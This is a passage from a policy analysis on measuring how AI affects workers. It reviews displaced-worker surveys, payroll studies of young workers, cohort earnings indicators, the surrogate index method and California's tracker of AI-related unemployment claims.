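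The choice of measure mattered in older research too. *The impact of technology on displacement*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used the displaced worker survey to study reemployment. In that article, displaced workers were less likely to find new jobs if their industry used more computers or did more research and development, but there was no such effect when the measure of technology was productivity or computer investment.

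Time without work is therefore an incomplete measure of AI's harm. The link that Fallick and colleagues found between joblessness and lasting losses may hold for displaced workers on average, but workers in Braxton and Taska's data who found jobs within seven weeks still lost more earnings if they came from a fast-changing occupation. An indicator of AI displacement also needs to measure pay in the new job.

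Findings on age also differ. Older workers lost more in Goldman's data. Kogan and colleagues found the same for labour-augmenting technology, but little difference by age for labour-saving technology. Braxton and Taska also found little difference by age. An agency should therefore publish results by age, but it has no good reason to assume that older workers will lose the most.

### The first workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

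In October 2026 Mei published a second analysis, this time of people who had recently lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI. He used the displaced worker survey to compare them with other displaced workers. The analysis covered more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

Lichtenberg reported that since 2025, workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs have taken about a month longer to find a new job. They were also roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their previous job. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

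Workers aged 35 and over who were displaced by technology took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than workers displaced for other reasons. For younger workers, the difference was about three weeks. The younger group also went through fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work, and fewer of them held a second job alongside it.

Older people have a harder time after any job loss. Among all long-tenured workers displaced from 2023 to 2025, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 had a job in January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. If Mei compared older AI-exposed workers with displaced workers of all ages, part of the five weeks would reflect age rather than AI. Comparing workers within each age group would remove that problem.

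### How far to trust the October results

The figure for unemployment after a year is the hardest to interpret. The interviews took place in January 2026, so almost everyone who lost a job in 2025 had lost it less than a year earlier. The 10-point gap therefore probably depends on some extrapolation from shorter periods.

The short window also affects the estimate of an extra month of job search. Suppose three people from exposed jobs need 10, 30 and 70 weeks to find work, and three others need 10, 26 and 40. The exposed workers take about 11 weeks longer on average. But if an interviewer reaches all six after 50 weeks and counts only finished searches, the exposed workers appear to find work about 5 weeks faster, because the longest search is missing. If Mei counted only people who had found jobs, the true gap is probably more than a month.

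The sample is also much smaller than 15,000 for the relevant years. The 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025 correspond to about 2,200 respondents. If a third of them lost their jobs in 2025 and a quarter of those came from AI-exposed occupations, the exposed group would contain about 190 people. If 30 percent of that group were unemployed, compared with 20 percent of the others, the margin of error on the 10-point gap would be about 6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 4 to 16 points.

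The age comparison is even weaker. Splitting 190 people by age leaves perhaps 95 in each half. If the standard deviation of search times is 15 weeks, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is close to four weeks, and Goldman reported a difference of two weeks. The difference may well be real, since earlier technologies produced the same pattern, but these data aren't enough to establish it.

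Recall error matters less than usual for job losses in 2025. It is a bigger problem for comparisons with earlier years, because people may be more likely to report older losses if they were painful. If so, a recent deterioration would look smaller than it was.

The other big weakness is that the analysis uses an exposure score to decide whether AI caused a job loss. It therefore counts a software developer laid off because the employer had overhired as displaced by AI, and leaves out a warehouse worker whose employer closed because a rival used AI.

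Goldman's data go back far enough to help check whether AI explains the longer job searches. If people from the same occupations also took a month longer to find work in 2018 or 2019, AI can't be the explanation. If the gap opened in 2022, as interest rates rose, AI would be a doubtful explanation. A gap that appeared only as companies began using AI agents would be much better evidence that AI was responsible.

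A slow labour market makes it harder to isolate the effect of technology on displaced workers. Mei and his colleague Manuel Abecasis wrote that hiring was low and that unemployed people were finding it harder than usual to get work, according to Goldman Sachs' *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market*. Comparing displaced workers with each other removes the part of the slowdown that affects all of them, but not any extra weakness in office and technology jobs. The next groups of displaced workers may not provide a cleaner test. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects low hiring and low layoffs to last another year.

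Goldman wrote this research for its clients, and it hasn't gone through academic review. The bank also publishes forecasts of AI displacement. Its estimate of the share of American workers displaced was 6 to 7 percent in April and one in 11 by October. The results shouldn't be dismissed for these reasons, but other researchers should repeat them. They could do so fairly easily because they already have access to the survey answers, and they could test whether the one-month result holds with a different exposure score.

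### Ten-year losses

Lichtenberg's account of the October findings covers time without work, unemployment and temporary jobs, but not what AI-exposed workers earn in their new jobs. He does cite the official figure of 49 percent for workers matching their old pay, but it isn't limited to AI-exposed workers. The October results therefore don't yet show how much pay these workers lose in the first year, let alone in the tenth.

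The April study's ten-year figure may not apply to the claims processor. The two cases match on only one early measure, the extra month of searching, and Braxton and Taska found that workers with the same search times can have different pay losses. If the figure did apply, the claims processor's shortfall in 2036 would be $6,000.

The first workers displaced by AI may also differ from those displaced later. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), but the people displaced in 2025 lost their jobs outside a recession. In the April study, a recession widened the gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers by about three weeks of unemployment and by 5 percentage points in the risk of becoming unemployed again. If AI layoffs come in the next recession,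 estimates based on the 2025 group would understate the losses.

AI may also displace different kinds of workers than earlier technologies did. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used a model based on two centuries of innovation to predict that AI will favour less educated and lower-paid occupations, reversing the earlier pattern. More of the displaced would then be well-paid graduates. The evidence is mixed on whether this would make losses smaller or larger. College-educated workers lost about half as much as others in the April data, but better-paid workers suffered most from labour-augmenting technology in Kogan and colleagues' results.

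The displaced worker survey can't settle the question because its next round, in January 2028, will be the last to include people who lost jobs in 2025. That round will cover jobs lost from 2025 to 2027, so it will show how the 2025 group is doing at most three years after the loss. Wage records can follow those workers for longer, but they won't cover ten full years for the whole group until the end of 2035.

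## Measuring harm to workers who are never hired

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims processors. About ten of them leave each year to retire or take other jobs, and the insurer has always hired trainees to replace them. Then the insurer buys software that reads claims, and it stops recruiting. Three years later it has about 70 claims processors and has not laid anyone off.

The insurer has displaced nobody, so the lost jobs would not appear in the displaced worker survey, layoff notices or unemployment claims, and the decline is too slow to meet the mass-layoff rule. But 30 people who would have become claims processors have had to do something else. Nobody knows who they are, because the insurer never made them an offer, and they have no former pay to measure a loss against.

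Unemployment figures include some workers who are never hired, but often assign them to the wrong occupation. Atkinson and Yamco point out in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, that interviewers record the job an unemployed person last held. A graduate who waited tables as a student and can't find work as a programmer therefore counts as an unemployed waiter. When researchers compare exposed and unexposed occupations, this graduate adds to unemployment in the unexposed group, which makes the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

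### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence on missing young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups with employment in the other three.

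| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

Employment in the exposed groups fell by 11 percent, from an index of 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with the less exposed groups, it would have reached 110, so the shortfall was 19 percent. This doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

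As with other exposure comparisons, the 19 percent shortfall is too high if people shut out of exposed jobs took less exposed ones instead. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the exposed groups. By June 2026, those groups had lost about six workers and the others had gained about four. In the extreme case, all four would have worked in exposed jobs without AI. The other groups would then not have grown, so the benchmark would be 100 instead of 110, and the shortfall would be 11 percent. That benchmark is probably too low, though, because these firms expanded their total workforce by about 6 percent and employed more people in every older age group.

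Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Among young workers, employment fell mainly in occupations where people have AI carry out tasks on its own, and it held steady or grew where they use it mainly as an assistant.

Base pay hardly differed between exposed and unexposed occupations, even for new hires. An indicator based on starting salaries would have shown nothing unusual.

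### Doubts about the payroll gap

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers was about 18 percentage points. It fell to 9 points, barely distinguishable from zero, after they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation. They give two possible reasons. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Or AI may do the most harm where the work relies on knowledge learned in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

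The gap between exposed and other occupations was also changing before ChatGPT's release. But by November 2022 it was back to roughly its pre-pandemic level, so the later relative decline in exposed occupations isn't just the end of a pandemic boom.

The difference between the payroll records and national surveys is harder to dismiss. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll sample and only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau runs. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that revised survey weights explain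 part of it. A government could reasonably use the payroll series to track the timing and direction of changes in young workers' employment, but it should not multiply the 19 percent by the national workforce to estimate the number of missing jobs.

### Fewer hires or more departures

A group of young workers could shrink because employers are hiring fewer people or because more people are leaving. The distinction matters because later pay can be compared with earnings from a job someone left, but people who were never hired have no earnings from that job.

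Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to hiring. Employers have been hiring and losing fewer people since 2022. Young workers' departure rate fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, while the gap in hiring rates opened after 2022.

Atkinson and Yamco reached a similar conclusion from the monthly household survey, using workers aged 20 to 24 and the most exposed third of occupations. Layoffs had not risen, and unemployed people were finding jobs at about the same rate as other groups. But fewer people were moving straight into work from outside the labour force, as many graduates do. Among young people entering the labour force, the share who found a highly exposed job within a month had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. They estimate that even if every missing worker had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen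 by only 0.1 percentage points.

How much of a fall in employment is attributed to hiring rather than departures also depends on what counts as a hire. Suppose a firm used to hire 20 trainees a quarter, all of whom stayed, while 20 existing employees left. Now six of the 20 trainees leave within the quarter and nothing else changes, so the firm shrinks by six. A researcher who counts every hire finds that departures rose from 20 to 26 and hiring did not change. A researcher who counts only hires still employed at the end of the quarter finds that hiring fell from 20 to 14 and departures did not change.

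*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies both definitions of a hire to federal data built from wage records. Hiring accounted for about a fifth of young workers' relative net losses in exposed industries when every hire was counted, and about three-fifths when only hires who lasted to the end of the quarter were counted. An agency should choose the second definition, because a job that lasts a few weeks is a poor start to a career, and it should keep that definition from year to year.

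Young workers can also lose more than older ones when employers cut hiring equally at all ages, because a larger share of them is hired each year. If an industry cuts hiring by a fifth, yearly hires might fall from 30 to 24 per 100 young workers but only from 10 to 8 per 100 older workers. Meng and Chen found that young workers' hiring in exposed industries, relative to other industries, held up better than it would have if it had changed in proportion to older workers' hiring. Trainees can therefore bear most of the loss even if employers aren't specifically replacing them with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found a similar gap between exposed and unexposed occupations among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the two groups of occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

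### The same pattern after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen also checked whether young workers had fallen behind in the same industries before generative AI existed. The table shows changes in employment in 21 states, in log points.

| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
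| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative loss of young workers in exposed industries | 16.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |

The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers, minus the same gap for older workers. From 2022 to 2025, employment in exposed industries did 22.5 points worse than in other industries for young workers and 4.7 points worse for older workers, a difference of 17.8 points.

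The recent loss is about the same size as the two earlier ones, so causes other than AI can produce a loss this large. But the earlier losses followed recessions, and the recent one did not. In three-year periods outside the 2007–2009 recession, young workers' relative position usually changed by no more than 8 points in either direction. Whatever the cause, young people have lost access to jobs in exposed industries about as much as they would in a recession, while older workers' employment there has held up.

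Something other than AI may have caused the loss. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a loss as large as the real one. Problems common to a whole sector could therefore explain much of the pattern. In the household survey, the relative loss was 12.7 points when they added up national employment, but only 2 points when they gave equal weight to each occupation in each state.

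### Evidence from other countries

Employment can also stay level while opportunities for young people shrink. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer permanent contracts were also ending, and firms that use AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. If a company that used to hire ten people and lose ten each year now hires seven and loses seven, its headcount is the same but three fewer people are hired. A measure of total employment, such as the Stanford one, would miss that drop in hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the French decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

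Swedish researchers used register data on the entire workforce up to June 2025 to compare occupations within the same employer, so the results can't be explained by exposed workers happening to work for struggling firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 6.5 percent relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The researchers attributed the general fall in job advertisements mainly to the weak economy.

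MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, however, describes a Statistics Canada study that found little evidence AI had caused the decline. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little AI exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Any indicator for young people should therefore show exposed and unexposed groups side by side, since a fall in both suggests a cause beyond AI.

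### Whether a bad start lasts

All of these studies count jobs rather than tracking the people who weren't hired, so the best guide to those people's later earnings is research on people who left university during recessions.

Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, linked Canadian men's university records to their later earnings. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by about 5 percentage points, lowered graduates' earnings by about 9 percent at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If the loss shrank steadily, it would total about half a year's pay.

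*The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Kahn, 2010) found much larger effects for white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Each extra point of national unemployment lowered their starting wages by 6 to 7 percent, and they were still earning about 2.5 percent less 15 years later. The Canadian estimate is less than 2 percent per point. Kahn measured the effect of national unemployment using only about a decade of graduating classes, so the Canadian figure is probably the safer guide to the size of the loss. Both studies show that the loss can last about ten years.

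The half year of pay that graduates lose is much less than the 1.4 years of pay that men displaced at times of low unemployment lost over two decades. But the graduate figure is an average that includes those who found good jobs on time, while the displacement figure covers only men who lost a job.

The Canadian graduates recovered mainly by moving from worse employers to better ones. That may not work for someone shut out of an occupation by AI. After a recession, insurers start hiring trainees again, and a graduate who spent two years in a call centre can apply. If software now does the trainees' work, there may be no trainee jobs at any insurer.

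AI could also do less damage than a recession. A recession cuts hiring almost everywhere, whereas American firms in the payroll study employed more young people in occupations less exposed to AI. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a claims processor may lose nothing. The harm depends on what the alternative jobs pay and whether the pay gap closes, and researchers can only learn this by following the people affected.

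### An indicator for people starting work

The procedure resembles the one for displaced workers, except that earlier groups of school leavers provide the counterfactual.

1. Use education records to list everyone who left school, college or university in a given year, including those who dropped out. A list of people who started their first job would exclude those who never found one and would move late starters into a later year's group.
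2. Give each subject an AI exposure score. School leavers have no former occupation, so the agency has to use the jobs that earlier students of the subject took. If half of them went into work with a score of 0.8 and half into work with a score of 0.2, the subject scores 0.5. People who left without a specialised qualification can be scored by their level of education and local area.
3. Measure earnings after inflation in the first, third and fifth full calendar years after leaving. For people who left in 2026, those years are 2027, 2029 and 2031.
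4. Compare average earnings with those of earlier cohorts who studied the same subject.
5. Subtract the change over the same period in subjects with little exposure.

The table applies these steps to first-year earnings in a hypothetical state where 1,000 people in each cohort studied accounting, the exposed subject, and 1,000 studied nursing.

| | Accounting, earlier cohort | Accounting, 2026 cohort | Nursing, earlier cohort | Nursing, 2026 cohort |
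|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with earnings | 900 | 800 | 920 | 920 |
| Their average earnings | $50,000 | $51,000 | $52,000 | $53,000 |
| Average for all 1,000 | $45,000 | $40,800 | $47,840 | $48,760 |

Among people with earnings, accounting graduates and nurses both earn about 2 percent more than before, so the composition effect hides the accounting graduates' loss. Average earnings across all 1,000 accounting graduates, including those with no earnings, fell by 9 percent, while the nurses' average rose by 2 percent, so the estimated loss is 11 percentage points.

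The US Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes programme already links some universities' graduate records to wage records and publishes earnings one, five and ten years after graduation. It could supply much of the data, but its earnings figures exclude graduates with little or no work, and it does not cover people who never went to college.

### Choosing the earlier cohorts

People who left education between 2016 and 2019 reached their fifth year between 2021 and 2024, when the pandemic and high inflation were distorting earnings. An agency that wants a comparison group with five years free of those distortions has to use people who left by 2014, but they started work while employers were still recovering from the 2007–2009 recession. If that recession was still lowering their fifth-year earnings by 5 percent, a new cohort that had lost 5 percent to AI would seem unharmed by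 comparison.

The agency can reduce this problem by adjusting each earlier cohort for the unemployment rate in the year it left education, as the recession studies do. It should also publish a separate result for each cohort, so that readers can see how much the choice of cohort affects the result.

Students may also stay in education when jobs are scarce. Those who still leave may be the ones with good offers, which would make the cohort's earnings look better. To check for this, the agency could repeat the comparison for everyone born in the same year, whether or not they have left education. Kahn used year of birth for a similar purpose.

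### People with no earnings record

In the example, 200 of the 2026 accounting graduates have no recorded earnings, compared with 100 in the earlier cohort. For both cohorts, the agency should treat missing earnings as it would for displaced workers, adding any income it finds in other records and counting the rest as zero.

Students need separate treatment because someone in a master's programme has chosen to earn little for now. Enrolment records can identify them. Suppose 60 of the 200 are studying, compared with 40 of the earlier 100. Excluding students, average earnings fell from $46,875 to $43,404, or about 7 percent instead of 9. But some of the extra 20 may have gone back to university because nobody would hire them. The agency should publish the share who are studying beside the first-year figure, and include everyone in the third-year and fifth-year figures, when most will have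 finished.

Emigrants' losses are harder to measure because their earnings abroad don't appear in domestic tax records. Counting those earnings as zero would overstate the loss. If the number of people emigrating has changed little between cohorts, comparing the cohorts will remove most of this error.

### Reading the first, third and fifth years

A first-year earnings loss can't show whether people face lasting harm or only started late. Judging roughly by the Canadian results, a loss of 9 percent in the first year that shrinks to about 5 percent by the fifth would be in line with a recession. If accounting graduates started 9 percent behind and were still 8 percent behind in the fifth year, they would be recovering much more slowly than people who graduated in a recession.

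Estimates for subjects with few people will be unreliable. If individual earnings have a standard deviation of $30,000, comparing four groups of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about $3,100 at 90 percent confidence, or 7 percent of average pay. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 2 percent. Most states would need to combine several exposed subjects or pool their records with other states.

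The first-year figures for people who leave education in 2026 could be ready in 2028, and the fifth-year figures in 2032. Neither would include older people who would have moved into the insurer's vacant jobs from worse-paid work. Wage records could also cover some of them if the agency tracked how many workers in their thirties and forties move from low-paying industries into exposed ones each year, and what they earn afterwards.

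## Predicting long-run losses from the first year

To warn about lasting losses early, an agency has to predict them from signals in the first year or so after displacement. Records of workers displaced in the past cover both that period and later years, so researchers can see which early signals tended to go with lasting losses.

### What an agency can see in the first year

| Early signal | Where to find it | What it can miss |
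|---|---|---|
| Time to a new job | Wage records (to the nearest quarter), household surveys | Lower pay in the new job |
| Earnings two and four quarters after the job loss, relative to before | Wage records | Whether the shortfall comes from hours or hourly pay |
| Change of occupation or industry | Surveys for occupation, wage records for industry | Whether the move was up or down |
| Pay level of the new employer | Wage records | Most of the loss, at least in the United States |
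| Hours | Surveys, and wage records in Washington State | Lower hourly pay |
| Repeat job loss | Wage records, as another change of employer or a gap | Losses after the first year |

Time to a new job is the simplest signal, and longer spells without work tend to precede larger earnings losses years later. But people who find work quickly can still take large pay cuts, so an agency also needs to track pay.

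First-year earnings predict well which groups will lose most. Athey and colleagues built their model of Swedish workplace closures from first-year earnings alone, and it ranked workers correctly by their losses over seven years. Models built on earnings from the third, fifth or seventh year identified much the same people. However, the gap between groups narrowed over time. The worst-hit tenth of workers lost about eight times as much as the least-hit tenth in the first year, but only four times as much in the fifth.

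Displaced workers in Washington State regained most of their hours but little of their hourly pay, so a low hourly rate in the new job is a worse sign for long-run earnings than a few months of short hours. Having no work after a year is a worse sign than either.

Changing industry also predicts larger losses, as it did for manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2024 study by Neffke and colleagues, in which displaced workers who moved into more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would have earned had they not been displaced, while those who moved into less skilled jobs never caught up.

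The new employer's pay level is a weak predictor of long-run losses in the United States, where it explains at most a quarter of the earnings loss. It should work better in countries such as Portugal.

Evidence on repeat job loss is less direct. Displaced workers are more likely than others to lose another job in the next couple of years. Manning and Aguirre also cite a study by Figueiredo and colleagues, in which displacement lowered people's chances of having a permanent job by 19 percent within a year and by 12 percent after five years. Neither finding shows that a second job loss in the first year predicts a larger earnings loss in the tenth, but an agency could check this in old wage records.

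### The surrogate index

The crudest way to use these signals is to multiply the first-year loss by a fixed number. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run experiments, calls this an "autosurrogate". Swedish workers lost 24 percent of their earnings in the first year and 8 percent in the tenth, so the multiplier would be one third. Davis and von Wachter's figures for American men displaced in expansions are 23 percent and about 10 percent, so it would be about 0.43. For a first-year loss of 30 percent, the predicted tenth-year loss would be 10 percent with the Swedish multiplier and 13 percent with the American one. Neither multiplier accounts for whether people are out of work or in worse jobs.

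Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes instead. The term surrogate comes from medicine, where researchers may use the size of a tumour to judge a cancer treatment before they know how long patients will live. The method has four steps:

1. Find an older group of people whose early outcomes and long-run outcomes are both on record.
2. Run a regression that predicts the long-run outcome from the early outcomes and from traits people had beforehand, such as age and past earnings.
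3. Apply that regression to a newer group whose long-run outcomes aren't known yet. The predicted long-run outcome for each person is the surrogate index.
4. Subtract the average index of people who did not receive the treatment from the average index of those who did. The treatment could be a training programme or, for this purpose, a job loss.

In the simplest case, the answer is

long-run effect = Σⱼ *γ*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

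where *d*ⱼ is the treatment's effect on early outcome *j* in the new group, and *γ*ⱼ is the weight that the regression on the old group gave to that outcome.

The result is correct only under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** After allowing for their recorded traits, the treated and untreated people in the new group would have fared alike without the treatment.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early outcomes in the regression.
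- **Comparability.** People with the same traits and early outcomes go on to the same long-run outcomes, on average, in the old group and the new one.

### A test on job training

Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Riverside administrators had assigned people to the programme at random, and researchers had followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

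The test was to predict Riverside's long-run results without using them. The regression used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and the early outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare payments.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect in those quarters | Surrogate index | Actual nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points | 6.4 points |
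| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's effect faded, so assuming after one year that it would last would have overstated the benefit by more than 70 percent. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the actual effect. With four, it was about 25 percent too low for employment and 30 percent too low for earnings. An agency that uses the index for displaced workers should therefore issue a provisional estimate after a year and revise it two quarters later.

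Athey, Chetty and colleagues could also test two of the assumptions because they had the real outcomes. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of data but looked reasonable with about five or more. Comparability failed even with twelve quarters, although Riverside differed from the other places by only 1 or 2 percentage points of employment.

The predictions depend mostly on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, six quarters of data were consistent with any effect on employment from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The test also covered welfare recipients, who differ a great deal from people with long-held jobs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices recording which early outcomes were enough to predict which long-run effects. The library would need a separate entry for job loss.

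### Using the index for displaced workers

An agency can make the method more reliable by estimating the regression only on people who lost their jobs. Suppose two people with the same past earnings each earn $50,000 this year, but one has just started a new job after a layoff and the other has held the same job for ten years. The new hire is more likely to lose the job, so a regression that treats them alike would predict too small a loss for that person. The agency can use old wage records to identify people who left in a mass layoff.

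The following numbers are invented. The agency takes people displaced in 2014 and calculates their earnings losses in the tenth year relative to a comparison group, counting people without earnings as zeros. It then groups both these people and those displaced in 2026 by their situation four quarters after the job loss.

| Four quarters after the job loss | Tenth-year loss of the 2014 cohort | Share of the 2014 cohort | Share of the 2026 cohort |
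|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the old occupation | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Working in another occupation | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| No earnings | 40% | 10% | 20% |

The average loss for the 2014 cohort is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 40, or 10.9 percent. With the 2026 shares, it is 15.6 percent. For workers like the claims processor, who would have earned $66,300 in the tenth year, the predicted annual shortfall rises from about $7,200 to $10,300. The agency could report this prediction in 2028, eight years before the 2026 cohort's tenth year.

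A real index would use a regression with more signals and with traits such as age. Before publishing the index, the agency should test it on a cohort whose later earnings are already known. For example, the agency could use data on people displaced in 2008 to predict the fifth-year losses of people displaced in 2014, then compare the prediction with their actual losses in 2019.

### How AI could break the link

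The 15 percent loss is an average for people who changed occupation, including some who later returned to their old one. If software has taken over the old work everywhere by 2028, people displaced in 2026 will not be able to return. Suppose the loss is then 25 percent instead of 15 for people in another occupation, and 50 percent instead of 40 for people with no earnings. The true average for the 2026 cohort would be 21.6 percent, but the index would still predict 15.6 because the first-year data would be the same.

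First-year losses could be most misleading for the workers who seem safest. Someone who soon finds another claims job is counted as losing 4 percent of earnings, but may lose that job too when the new employer buys the same software.

Help that earlier workers received can also distort the prediction. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that when people in the old data benefited from later investments, the regression attributes those gains to their early outcomes. If many people displaced in 2014 retrained in their third year, the index's prediction for the 2026 cohort includes the same retraining with the same results. Those results may depend on the state of the labour market. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes a study of displaced workers in which the gains from training came mainly in the most recent years, when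 employers were competing hardest for staff.

Some traits that affect pay don't appear in any record. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examines how hidden influences like these can undermine the surrogate index. An able person may do well in both the first year and the tenth without the early success causing the later success. A government that pushed everyone into quick jobs would then improve the early signals without improving later pay, and could even lower it if people gave up jobs that would have suited them better. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where the short-run result improves and the long-run result gets worse.

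AI could also shrink the measured loss by lowering the pay of the comparison group. Among the worst-hit tenth of Swedish workers, much of the apparent recovery came from falling earnings among similar people who had not been displaced. An index based on that pattern would count the comparison group's falling earnings as recovery.

To limit these errors, the agency can estimate a second, pessimistic index using only people displaced from occupations that earlier technology had shrunk, and publish both indexes. It can also check the predictions every year. People displaced in 2024 will have third-year earnings in 2027, so if their losses are much larger than the index predicted, the agency will know seven years before the tenth-year figures are available.

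### California's tracker of unemployment claims

California publishes the fastest official data on job loss in AI-exposed occupations. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, introduced a tracker that the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, updates each month with the state's employment department. It works as follows:

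1. People who claim unemployment benefits choose their last occupation from a list.
2. The researchers give each occupation two AI exposure scores, one for what language models could do and one for what people use Claude to do.
3. They classify a claim as high exposure if its score is in the top quarter, which means at least 0.49 on the potential measure.
4. They count the claims in each group every month and break them down by education, industry, region and other traits.

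Hyman and colleagues use a crude occupation list, so they have to average the exposure scores of quite different jobs. In their technical appendix, one code includes both insurance policy clerks, who score 0.83, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. Everyone with that code gets 0.53 and counts as highly exposed.

The June report found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Those occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims from 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8 percent from 2017 to 2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. The result also held with exposure scores from March 2026.

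Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations, they rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from workers in highly exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and sharply in the information and professional services industries. In the information industry, they have since returned to their earlier level, according to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026).

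Hyman and colleagues don't attribute these increases to AI, because technology companies were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT came out. However, they think the pandemic is a weaker explanation for claims that were still high in 2026.

To check that the tracker would detect AI layoffs, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Claims from their workers jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of the affected workers claimed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that the tracker can detect large, announced layoffs, but it provides little evidence about small ones, and many displaced workers never file a claim.

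The latest update to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) covers October. After seasonal adjustment, the three-month average of highly exposed claims fell 1.3 percent to about 49,800 on the potential measure, and 2.0 percent to about 64,500 on the measure based on Claude use. Both changes were within the normal range. The next figures are due on December 17.

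An unemployment claim records that someone lost a job and applied for benefits, but not what they earn afterwards. If the tracker shows 50,000 claims from workers highly exposed to AI in each of two months, it will show no change even if the first group returns to its old pay within weeks and the second takes a permanent 20 percent pay cut.

The state could fill this gap by linking each benefit claim to the wage reports that employers already file. The claim would give the person's occupation, which most wage reports lack, and the wage reports would give their earnings before the job loss and two, four and six quarters after it. These data would be enough to calculate a surrogate index for people who claim benefits.

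### Who is least able to adapt

The tracker can't identify anyone until they have lost a job. Brookings offers a guide that a government could use beforehand. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, summarise an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations. It combines four characteristics of the people in each one:

- their savings, after subtracting debts such as credit card balances
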